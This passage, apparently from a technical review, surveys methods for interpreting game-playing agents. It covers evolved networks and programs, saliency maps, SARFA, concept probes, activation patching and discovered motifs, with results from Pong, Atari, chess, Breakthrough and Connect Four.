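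A feature ranking would miss most of this. With independent filling, the average size of the Shapley credits for the network's score is 2.5 for p, 2.25 for b and 0 for e. The ranking correctly puts the opponent's paddle last, but it does not show the six exceptions. The constant gets no credit because it is the same in every state. Raising it from 0.65 to 3 would leave every credit unchanged, but the paddle would then also move up when it was level with the ball or up to two steps above it. The network would agree with the reference rule on 73 combinations instead of 94.

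Reading the weights can also expose a shortcut. The network 0.5b + 0.4e − p + 0.65 makes the same moves in every training game, so its fitness would be identical, but anyone who reads the formula can see the weight of 0.4 on e.

### Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, the player taps to make a bird jump through gaps between pipes. *AI Game Agents Based on Evolutionary Search and (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Thurler, Montes and colleagues, 2021) uses the game to compare NEAT with two forms of reinforcement learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts a policy network by gradients. All three produced agents that could play, but NEAT did best and reached the goal of never losing. This result doesn't show that the evolved network is transparent, because a large evolved network could also play well.

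A NEAT player from 2019 shows how small a successful network for this game can be. Cordeiro, Serafim and colleagues, in *A Minimal Training Strategy to Play Flappy Bird Indefinitely with NEAT*, gave it three inputs: the vertical positions of the bird, the tip of the lower pipe and the centre of the opening. They evolved 30 networks at a time on three short courses, each with three pairs of pipes. After about 20 generations the scores levelled off, and the best network later passed more than 10,000 pairs of pipes in the full game. It had no hidden nodes, although the settings made adding nodes very likely. The network computes

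0.6285 × bird − 1.5107 × pipe + 1.6638 × centre − 1.0770

and an S-shaped function turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The bird jumps if that number is at least 0.4.

Cordeiro and colleagues interpret the first weight. Vertical positions increase down the screen, so a low-flying bird has a larger sum and is more likely to jump. The other two weights can be considered together if all the openings are equally tall, as in the ordinary game, because the pipe's tip is then always the same distance below the centre. Lowering the opening by one pixel raises the sum by 1.6638 − 1.5107, or about 0.15. A lower opening would make the bird jump sooner and fly higher, when it needs to fly lower.

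The published weights therefore cannot explain the bird's success unless the openings varied in height or the inputs differed from their description. The network is small enough that a reader can find this problem with one subtraction. A similar mistake in the description of the inputs would be much harder to notice in a deep policy.

### Fair bids in a bargaining game

When an evolved network is too hard to read directly, researchers can apply feature attribution to it, as with any other network. *Interpretation of Neural Network Players for a Generalized Divide the Dollar Game* (Greenwood, Abbass and Hussein, 2023) does this for players of a bargaining game. In the game's basic form, each player asks for part of a dollar. If the requests total a dollar or less, all the players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

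The researchers had earlier evolved groups of three networks that made fair bids with high totals. They used SHAP to study individual bids and the players' overall behaviour, and were surprised to find that the players were both altruistic and exploitative.

Fair bids are weak evidence of a fair strategy. Suppose all three players normally ask for 33 cents. One might ask for less when another player asks for more, while a second might ask for more when another player asks for less. As long as everyone asks for 33 cents, the two strategies look the same. Attribution can show that a bid rises or falls with a particular input, but not whether that response keeps the bids fair. To test that, a researcher could change one player's bids, replay the game and see whether the others still settle on equal shares.

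### Evolving programs for Atari

The review *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) covers both applying explanation methods to evolved systems and using evolution to produce explanations. A policy evolved to be readable needs no separate explanation. Genetic programming evolves programs instead of networks. A computer creates random programs, tests them, discards the worst, and replaces them with altered or combined copies of the rest. *Gegelati* (2020) describes an extension, tangled program graphs, that links many small programs into a hierarchy of decisions.

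Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, evolved programs for 61 games. Each program had up to 40 nodes, each of which applied a simple function, such as an average or a comparison, to the screen's pixels or to the results of other nodes. Every joystick action had its own output, and the program chose the action with the highest value. In each generation, the computer made nine mutated copies of the current program, and a copy that scored at least as well replaced it.

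In Kung-Fu Master, the programs from five evolutionary runs averaged 57,400 points, against 40,835 for the best deep agent in the comparison. Wilson and colleagues worked out that one of these programs alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step, and usually chooses the punch based on the average brightness of one colour on the screen. One of the researchers adopted the crouching punch after scoring higher with it than by playing normally.

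An even simpler program, for Centipede, ignored the screen and held the joystick down and to the left while firing continuously, which kept the player in a fairly safe corner. It scored well, but an attribution method would assign zero importance to every pixel. Later programs used the screen to dodge enemies, then usually returned to the corner.

Wilson and colleagues found such strategies disconcerting and attributed them to the fitness score. This was a program's total for a whole game, so a simple habit that worked well on average could displace a more responsive strategy. The Boxing program did respond to its opponent, trapping it against the ropes, but its code was harder to follow. The evolved programs also scored far below other agents in some games. In Breakout they averaged 13 points, while the best deep agent in the comparison scored 767. By 2026, code written by an AI agent had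 reached the game's maximum of 864.

### Removing unused code

Usually, only a small share of the nodes in these programs affects the output. The rest persist because they don't reduce fitness. They can even help the search, since mutations can change an unused node without affecting play, and a later mutation may connect it to the output.

A paddle player with 40 nodes might contain these four lines:

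1. x = b − p
2. y = e × e
3. z = the larger of x and x − 20
4. If b − e is greater than 3, output −1; otherwise output z.

The paddle moves up if the output is above zero. To find unused nodes, a computer traces backwards from the output through every value the output depends on. Here it reaches z, x and the inputs but not y, so deleting the second line, which computes y, cannot change any move. The third line affects the output, but z always equals x by simple algebra, so that line can also be deleted if x replaces z.

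The condition in the fourth line, which also appears in the hand-written trick shot, is riskier to remove. It is never true in training, so it would appear to do nothing in a record of the training games, but deleting it would change the move in 154 of the 1,000 possible states.

Wilson and colleagues trace backwards from the outputs to find a program's active nodes, and their diagram of the Kung-Fu Master program also leaves out actions the program never chose. Custode and Iacca simplified their evolved trees by hand, deleting conditions that always gave the same answer. If the evidence for such a deletion comes only from games already played, the shorter version may behave differently from the original in states those games didn't reach. Outside games, *EVOTER* (2022) found that evolved rule sets for preventing heart failure could be compressed and that only a few rules applied to each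 case.

### Evolved vision and decision trees

Custode and Iacca divided an Atari player into two parts. The first uses small image filters, each meant to find one object on the screen and return its coordinates. The second is a decision tree that chooses an action from those coordinates. One evolutionary algorithm evolved the filters while another evolved the trees. The researchers paired candidates from the two groups, and each candidate's fitness was its best score with any partner.

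Players were evolved five times for each version of three games, and the best player from each run was tested on 100 new games. In the harder versions, a random number of frames passes between decisions, which makes the effect of each action less predictable.

| Game | Average without frame skipping | Average with frame skipping | Best non-interpretable system with frame skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
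| Pong | 21.00 | −6.97 | 21 |
| Bowling | 220.20 | 189.68 | 260 |
| Boxing | 92.78 | 48.59 | 100 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the evolved players went from winning every point to losing most games. Readability alone probably does not explain the drop, because Wilson and colleagues reported an average of 20 in Pong for their evolved programs, even though the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Their programs could carry values from one step to the next, whereas the trees worked from the objects' current positions, which do not show which way the ball is moving.

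Custode and Iacca call the simplified policies extremely simple to interpret. The Boxing tree uses a single test to compare the two boxers' vertical positions, then either punches or moves up. The Pong tree has three tests, one of which compares the ball's vertical position with what appears to be the horizontal position of the agent's paddle. Since the paddle only moves up and down, this amounts to comparing the ball's height with a fixed number. None of the tests compares the heights of the ball and the paddle, so the tree cannot be following the ball as the reference agent does. A person can trace each of the tree's decisions in seconds without learning why it wins. It may depend on rallies that repeat almost exactly when there is no frame skipping.

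### Evolved features for board games

In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (2025), Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues evolved the features for a decision tree and used a standard algorithm to learn the tree itself. Each feature is a small program that checks a pattern on the board, such as whether two squares hold the same piece. The tree learns to predict a search-based agent's moves. It is therefore a surrogate, and its tests are not the agent's reasons for choosing those moves.

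For Tic-Tac-Toe (noughts and crosses), the researchers collected 319 positions and moves from 100 games against a random player. Evolution produced 1,000 features, but the tree used only 21 of them. In one position, the path through the tree checks that the player holds two squares in a column and that the third is empty, then recommends completing the line, a reason any player would recognise.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to translate the features into plain English, and one translation is misleading. According to it, the feature checks whether a certain corner is "not empty", and the answer is yes. Two steps later, the agent checks whether the same corner is empty, and the answer is again yes. The code is consistent because, when that corner is empty, the first feature actually checks whether a neighbouring square is empty too.

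Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four, was too complex for the method. Evolution produced 2,000 features from 439 examples of positions and moves, and the tree kept 379 of them. That is almost one feature per example, so the tree may have memorised many of the moves instead of finding general patterns. Eberhardinger and colleagues found both the tree and its individual paths too large to understand.

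The researchers attribute part of the problem to the fitness score, which rewarded features for being true in as many positions as possible. A feature that compares a square with itself gets a perfect score but carries no information. Many of the features in the tree looked at only one or two squares, too few to describe a threat to connect four. They propose rewarding features that cover more squares, and expanding the language in which features evolve to include the rules of the game and operations such as counting pieces.

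## Deep neural network agents

A person can read an evolved network with three weights as a formula. A deep policy is also a formula, and anyone with the file can look up every number in it, but the formula is far too long to follow.

### Why open weights are not enough

The Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) were small by current standards. Each passed a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels through four layers of image filters, then through a memory layer of 256 units that carried information from one frame to the next. The last layer gave a score for each joystick action and an estimate of the state's value. For Pong, which has six actions, the network has about 1.1 million weights and needs about 6.4 million multiplications per decision. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would take about 74 days to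 work out one move. The network therefore fails Lipton's test, which requires that a person be able to step through the calculation in reasonable time.

A single weight has no meaning on its own, so faster arithmetic would not solve the problem. Suppose a paddle-game network has two hidden units, the first computing 2b + e and the second b + p + e, and it moves up when the first is larger. Someone who looked at either unit alone would suspect a shortcut, because both depend on e, the opponent's paddle. But subtracting the second from the first cancels e and leaves b − p, so the network follows the reference rule. A deep policy can contain thousands of such cancellations, and they can change from state to state because many of its units output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative.

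Researchers therefore study deep policies mostly by experiment. They change the input, or the activity inside the network, and record how the output changes.

### Blurring parts of the screen

The method that Greydanus and colleagues introduced is a form of occlusion. It blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the action scores move:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

S = ½ × Σ (score of each action for I − its score for I′)²

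Here, I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. The sum runs over all actions. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in both directions takes 256 runs of the network per frame, and the values of S form the saliency map. A second map shows the change in the value estimate. The researchers preferred blurring to a grey square because a square adds edges, which a network might treat as an object.

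The Pong agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. The saliency maps suggested otherwise, because as the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle had a large effect and blurring the ball had almost none. The researchers concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent move predictably. That is plausible, but the method blurs only the current frame. The network's memory still holds information from earlier frames, so a faint ball on the map doesn't mean that the agent is ignoring the ball.

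A second experiment was more convincing because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They added a few pixels to the top of the screen that revealed which move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both groups played at or above human level. The researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but could do so with the maps in all three games tested. When 31 students watched videos of two such agents playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps.

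Blurring can therefore easily expose a shortcut that relies on something no sensible player would look at, such as hint pixels. It is harder to expose a shortcut that relies on an object a good player would also watch, such as the opponent's paddle.

### Singling out one move

Another drawback of blurring for board games is that the formula adds up the changes for all actions, so it highlights anything that alters the whole position. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate this with a chess position in which Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but earlier methods highlight it because removing a queen changes the value of every move.

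Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), removes one piece at a time and asks how the chosen move fares compared with the others. It starts from Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of its return after move a in state s, and turns the estimates into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, each legal move))

The first ingredient, Δp, is the fall in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears. This is specificity. The second, K, is for relevance, and it shrinks when the removal reshuffles the other moves:

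K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of shares differ. Here it compares the shares of the remaining moves before and after the removal, with both sets recalculated without the chosen move. The score S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose an agent rates three moves at 2, 1 and 0 and plays the first, which has a share of 0.67. Removing the agent's queen lowers all three ratings by 5. The shares stay the same, so the queen scores 0. Removing a knight that protects the chosen move lowers only that move's rating, from 2 to 0. Δp is then 0.45, K is 1, and the knight scores 0.62. Removing an enemy pawn raises the third move from 0 to 3. This pawn has little to do with why the first move is good. The relevance term K falls to 0.55, but the pawn still scores 0.48, so the term only reduces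 the credit such pieces get.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty club-level chess players, who each saw fifteen puzzles, with or without a map of Stockfish's move:

| Map shown with the puzzle | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Change in all moves and the value (blurring method) | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's value alone | 25% | 102 seconds |

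The study's text describes the last kind of map as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures. Either way, a poor map was worse than no map. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched their choices better than the other methods' scores did.

Both tests measure usefulness to people. A puzzle has one correct move, and a map that highlights the pieces involved works as a hint whether or not it reflects how the engine found the move. Pálsson also points out that SARFA can only score things that are present, so it cannot mark an empty square as important, although an open file is often the main reason for a move.

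### Hypotheses and tests

*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), examines the conclusions researchers had drawn from saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments only collected more maps. Some claims, such as that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, could not be tested.

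Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a fixed form that states which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher then changes the game state in a way that should leave the claim true, and checks whether the prediction holds. Blurring pixels doesn't count as such a change, because it produces screens that the game could never show. Changes that disturb several things at once, such as teleporting the player, don't count either.

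They applied this to the famous claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, moving the tunnel sideways should have moved the bright patch with it. Instead, the patch faded or grew depending on where the tunnel was, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. This rules out the general claim, though the agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in one particular place. Counting how often it hit the ball into the displaced tunnel would have been a more direct test than a second map.

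The maze game Amidar gave a clearer result. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, so it did depend on the score. But the score's brightness on the map hardly changed, and the changes in brightness correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). A third case tested the impression that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies did not affect their brightness.

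A more basic check is whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Pálsson cites work on images in which maps from untrained networks looked much like maps from trained ones. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, used this check to compare five methods on four Atari games. They add that one output of such a network can combine the value of the state with the advantage of the action, so a map may be explaining either.

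### The Pong shortcut on a saliency map

The Pong agents that failed once Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent are the best example of how a map can lead a viewer to the wrong hypothesis. A viewer who saw the opponent's paddle bright on the map would naturally conclude that the agent watches the opponent to shoot past it, but the agent actually uses the opponent to locate the ball.

To measure how much information the opponent's paddle provides, the researchers had an agent press buttons at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames. Random play shows that the shortcut is available from the first minutes of training, before the agent has any skill. The researchers compare the shortcut to the one in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, agents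 ran past it to the end.

The same group then turned this kind of test into a tool, *HackAtari* (2024), which offered 50 variations on 16 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues later found performance losses in every type of learning agent they tested, which suggests that reliance on shortcuts is not limited to the type of network in the Pong example.

### Removing pieces in Breakthrough

A researcher can compare many saliency methods in a board game with the same kind of intervention. Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson did this in 2021 with Breakthrough, on a board of five columns and six rows. Pieces move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. The first player to reach the far row wins, so there are no draws. They trained a network in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, on 630,000 games against itself. They explained the network's value output, which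 runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

They took 10,000 positions from the network's own games, each 10 to 30 moves in. The network played each position out against itself unchanged, with the piece that a saliency method ranked highest for the player to move removed, and with the lowest-ranked piece removed. They then sorted the positions into nine groups by the network's original evaluation. The table shows the share of games won in the most favourable group and in the group where the network rated the chances as equal.

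| Method | Favourable, highest removed | Favourable, lowest removed | Equal, highest removed | Equal, lowest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90% | 90% | 51% | 51% |
| Occlusion | 50% | 91% | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 51% | 91% | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley sampling | 51% | 90% | 38% | 58% |
| DeepLIFT | 51% | 91% | 35% | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 91% | 38% | 43% |
| GradientShap | 57% | 91% | 36% | 54% |
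| Gradient times input | 66% | 91% | 49% | 52% |

DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through the network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity for a neutral input, and GradientShap averages gradients over several baselines. In favourable positions, removing the piece that Shapley sampling or LIME ranked highest eliminated most of the advantage. The plain gradient was much less reliable, and in equal positions removing its highest-ranked piece had little effect.

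In favourable positions, removing the lowest-ranked piece made almost no difference, whichever method ranked it, so those results don't distinguish the methods. In equal positions, the player won less often without the pieces that occlusion, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients ranked last, so those pieces had some value. With Shapley sampling, the player won more often after losing the lowest-ranked piece. Pálsson's explanation is that players in Breakthrough often try to force each other into a position where every available move does damage, and having one piece fewer can sometimes prevent that.

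A second experiment tested each method's whole ranking of the pieces. Starting from positions where the player had a slight advantage, the researchers removed the player's pieces one after another, least important first, and played the game out each time. The win rate held up longest with LIME and Shapley sampling. Occlusion was one of the best methods at finding the single most important piece, but it did badly here, probably because it undervalues pieces that can stand in for each other. A third test measured how much credit each method gave the piece that would eventually reach the far row and win, four moves (two by each side) before it did so. LIME and Shapley sampling gave it high credit, but occlusion and the plain gradient didn't.

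Finally, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a surrogate model to predict a piece's saliency from facts a player would recognise. How far the piece had advanced mattered most, followed by facts such as whether it was the player's most advanced piece and where the player's pieces were centred. That matches the aim of the game, but it also raises the question of how much of the drop in wins a simple rule, such as always removing the most advanced piece, could produce. The comparison included no such rule, so the answer is unknown. Replaying the game also tests only whether a piece matters to the result. If a piece is vital to the game but has little effect on the network's evaluation, a faithful saliency map should not highlight it.

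### Agents that can play with missing information

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) shows how hiding part of an image can give badly misleading results. One method searched for the smallest set of pixels that keeps an image classifier's answer "bird" when all other pixels are random. The sets it found had outlines that resembled a bird's head in places where the photograph had none.

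Their solution is to train the agent on incomplete information from the start. In Connect Four, they hid the colours of some pieces at random during training. The input still showed which squares were occupied, so the network could always choose a legal move. Because the network is trained to respond to any set of visible colours, they can apply the Shapley formula without artificially filling in the hidden ones.

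| Training | Wins against a search program | Best moves found, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| All colours visible | 94% | 39 |
| Up to half hidden | 66% | 39 |
| Up to all hidden | 47% | 29 |

The search program simulated 1,000 games before each move. Wäldchen and colleagues chose the middle agent as a compromise for a tournament between saliency methods. Before each move, a method ranks the pieces by how much they matter to the move the agent would make with full information. The agent then has to move seeing only the colours of the top-ranked pieces, at most half of them. Two pairs of method and agent play each other, and the method that passes on more useful information should win more games.

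This design removes the doubt about impossible inputs, but only for agents trained this way. An existing Connect Four network would need retraining, and the table shows that retraining produces a weaker and therefore different player.

### XRL-Bench's fidelity measures

A benchmark from the games company NetEase avoids retraining by accepting artificial inputs. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, use four measures of fidelity:

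- Set the features with the highest credit to zero and count how often the agent still picks the same action. A low figure is good.
- Do the same with the features that have the lowest credit. A high figure is good.
- Add a little random noise to the high-credit features and measure how far the output moves. A large change is good.
- Add the noise to the low-credit features. A small change is good.

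Each result combines the scores for every possible number of altered features. A fifth measure, for stability, is the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the input.

The researchers tested seven methods on four games with named features, including Flappy Bird and a commercial basketball game with 520 features. Their own method, TabularSHAP, fits a large collection of decision trees to the network's actions and runs TreeSHAP on the trees. It did best on most of the zeroing tests, although its credits are exact only for the trees. In the game Lunar Lander, the agent kept its action in 12% of cases when the researchers zeroed the features TabularSHAP ranked highest, and in 69% when they zeroed those it ranked lowest. For SARFA the figures were 39% and 36%, so zeroing its highest-ranked features changed the action slightly less often than zeroing its lowest-ranked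 ones.

Gradient-based methods usually did better than SARFA and blurring on the noise tests, although the plain gradient did poorly in Breakthrough. These results don't really conflict, because the benchmark left out the plain gradient and used more refined versions, which also did reasonably well in Breakthrough. Gradients also describe the effect of a small change, such as slight noise, better than that of a large one, such as taking a piece off the board.

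Zeroing also has problems, because its effect depends on the game. In the paddle game a height of 0 is off the court, while in a pole-balancing game a speed of 0 is normal, so zeroing can destroy information in one game and supply false information in another. When the researchers blacked out the pixels ranked least important in Pong, the agent kept its action in only 15% to 17% of cases, whichever method had ranked them. Guessing among six actions would match about as often, so the test probably shows that blacked-out screens confuse the network and provides little evidence about the rankings. The benchmark also scored each method under two definitions of importance, with and without regard to sign, and kept the better result, which can help only methods that produce negative credits.

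The most persuasive evidence in *XRL-Bench* is a case in which an explanation helped engineers find a bug. Computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* kept attacking twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack once. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mostly to one feature, which recorded the skill as unavailable. Engineers found that the game's interface was wrongly reporting the fighter as off the ground after an attack. They tested this suggested cause by fixing the error, and the fighters learned the expert sequence.

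### Reading concepts inside the network

Every method so far assigns credit to inputs. A chess player would rather explain a move in terms of king safety or a pair of bishops, which no single square represents. Concept probing looks for such concepts in the network's internal activity. A researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activity of one layer, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the concept is present. If half of the positions contain the concept, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and 100% means that the layer's activity fully determines the answer.

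McGrath and others (2022) used probes to trace how AlphaZero learned chess. Pálsson recounts that they took many of their concepts from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation and probed different layers at different stages of training. Concepts about material appeared early, and subtler ones later. Lovering and others probed an AlphaZero-style Hex agent in a similar way and also tested its behaviour in positions where only a player who grasps the concept will find the right move. The agent began to pass these tests before the probes could find the concept in its network, because search led it to the right moves before training built the concept into the weights.

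Probes can only find concepts that somebody has thought of. Schut and others (first released in 2023, published in 2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not already have. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters by showing them positions with AlphaZero's choices, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because people could use what the researchers had extracted. With four players, though, it is hard to separate learning a new concept from ordinary practice on similar positions.

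### How far to trust a probe

A probe's high accuracy shows that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. For example, a paddle-game network could have three hidden units that copy b, p and e, and an output that computes b − p. A probe would read the opponent's height, e, perfectly from the hidden layer, even though that height never affects a move.

Pálsson measured the size of this gap using the versions of Stockfish's network that he had trained without certain concepts. Each one played 9,000 games against the normal version. The loss of strength, in points on the Elo rating scale used in chess, shows how much the concept was worth:

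| Concept missing from training | Loss of strength |
|---|---|
| One side has a queen and the other does not | 31.6 |
| Only one side has both bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has both rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has both knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately chosen to be unimportant, and its loss is within the margin of error. Pálsson then used three kinds of probe to look for all six concepts in the normal network, and compared the probes' accuracy with the concepts' importance.

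| Probe | Correlation of importance with accuracy | Correlation of importance with the fall in accuracy when the concept is missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Probe accuracy alone is a moderate guide to how much a concept is worth. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishops were worth twice as much. Comparing the normal network with one trained without the concept is a much better guide. Comparing it with an untrained network, as some researchers recommend, didn't help; the correlations were 0.64 to 0.72.

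These figures come from only six concepts, so a correlation of 0.73 would turn up by chance about one time in ten if accuracy and importance were unrelated. The better method also requires training a second network without the concept, but once that network exists, playing the two networks against each other measures the concept's importance without any probe.

Simple probes can also miss information that a network encodes. Pálsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. The rebuilt position shows whether White has a queen, so the 32 numbers must contain that fact. Yet as the rebuilding improved during training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate, while a small neural network used as a probe became more accurate. More powerful probes raise a common worry that they may learn the concept themselves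 instead of finding it, so neither kind of probe is reliable on its own.

### Look-ahead without search

Researchers have also asked whether a network can plan ahead in a single pass, without a separate search program. A saliency map cannot show this because future moves are not part of the input. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) lists several methods for examining the inside of a trained network, including activation patching. In this method, researchers copy some of the network's internal activations from a run on one position into a run on another and check whether the output changes. Unlike probing, this shows whether those activations affect the decision.

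In 2024, Jenner and others applied it to the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modelled on AlphaZero. On puzzles that require a sequence of moves, activity at the destination square of a later move had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice of first move. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network solves all of these puzzles, so the result shows that it looks ahead in some positions, but not how often.

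In 2025, Bush and others found similar evidence in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Using probes, they could predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would later push each box. When they changed that activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. Nobody had built planning into the network or trained it to predict the future, and its input shows only the current board.

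Findings like these reveal parts of a network's calculation, and they take much more work to produce than a saliency map. Poupart and colleagues favour such methods because they work on strong agents without changing them, but warn that explanations produced after training often have little predictive power and need better tests.

### Explaining moves with recurring motifs

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) explains what a good move leads to without examining the network's internals. It describes each idea, called a motif, as a short Python function that takes a board and returns true or false. For example, the motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones.

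BinProp collects chess motifs with the help of a language model. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif, and BinProp checks it against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. BinProp keeps the motif if it is true more often in the winning set, by more than one percentage point, and does not largely repeat a better one. To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp compares positions several moves after each. It picks motifs that are usually true after the better move and usually false after the worse one, favouring those that separate winning from losing positions in general. A language model then puts them into words.

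These explanations must do more than agree with the examples. Press and Golubev also create near misses, which are positions reached by playing the better move and then losing the advantage. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may be true after the good move and false after the bad one, but it is still true in the near misses, which shows that it has nothing to do with the advantage. They test each motif on eight unseen positions of each kind and score it by the lowest of the three accuracies.

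When simply asked to explain the moves, language models scored 8% on average, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3%. With BinProp, all eight models improved and the average rose to 24%. Fable 5 scored highest, but still only 30%. Choosing the best motif with hindsight from all eight models' selections would have given 66%, so much of the difficulty lies in picking the right motif for a position. The same procedure also found motifs in Go, draughts and shogi.

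Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two approaches without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes an even split. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so there may be no single explanation of a move that satisfies every expert.

Some motifs are easier to read than others. Most of Claude Opus 5's contain one idea, such as a dangerous passed pawn. Nineteen of Fable 5's twenty combine several ideas, so the same motif can be true for different reasons on different boards. One from GLM-5.2 counts material only in a block of squares in the middle of the board. Press and Golubev state that their score does not test whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish may never compute anything like "a bishop trapped by its own pawns", even when that is a good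 reason for a person to play the move it chose.

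## Measuring how interpretable a policy is

Press and Golubev could score a motif by checking it against new positions. Scoring a whole policy for readability is harder because researchers disagree about what readability means, and studies with people are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use proxies, quantities a computer can measure that should track how much effort a person needs to understand a policy.

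### Why counting parts is not enough

One common proxy for interpretability is the number of parts in a policy. Bastani and colleagues counted the nodes of their trees, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts leaves. This makes sense for comparing two trees that use the same features, but not for ranking a tree against a network, because the same number of parts can mean very different amounts of work.

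Suppose an agent has eight inputs and four actions. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units needs 448 weights and 36 constants, or 484 numbers in total. A balanced tree with 128 leaves needs 382 numbers: a feature and a cut-off for each of its 127 tests, and an action for each leaf. The totals are similar, but the network uses all 448 weights to choose a move, while the tree runs seven tests.

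Running time depends on the software, though it seems a fairer measure. Kohler and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison that timed neural networks against logical rules. A network can use fast array operations or a graphics chip, while the rules may run one step at a time.

### Rewriting policies as plain code

Kohler and colleagues deal with this by rewriting every policy in the same plain style before measuring it. They distilled trained deep networks from a public collection into linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. They used five sizes of each kind of tree and four sizes of network, for a total of 15 kinds of policy including the linear one. The 16 tasks were eight standard control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games, where the policies received information about objects instead of pixels.

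MountainCar, one of the control problems, shows what the rewriting does. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the state consists of its position x and its velocity v. Before the rewriting, the program loads a saved policy and calls a function named "predict", which hides the calculation. Afterwards, the linear policy computes three scores in full view:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
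- No push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The agent then picks the action with the highest score, which takes two comparisons. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the agent pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and the agent pushes left. In both cases it pushes the way the car is already rolling, which builds up the swing.

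The researchers ran each rewritten program for 100 episodes and recorded its time per action and its size in bytes. They used time as a proxy for how hard it is to work out one move, and size as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy.

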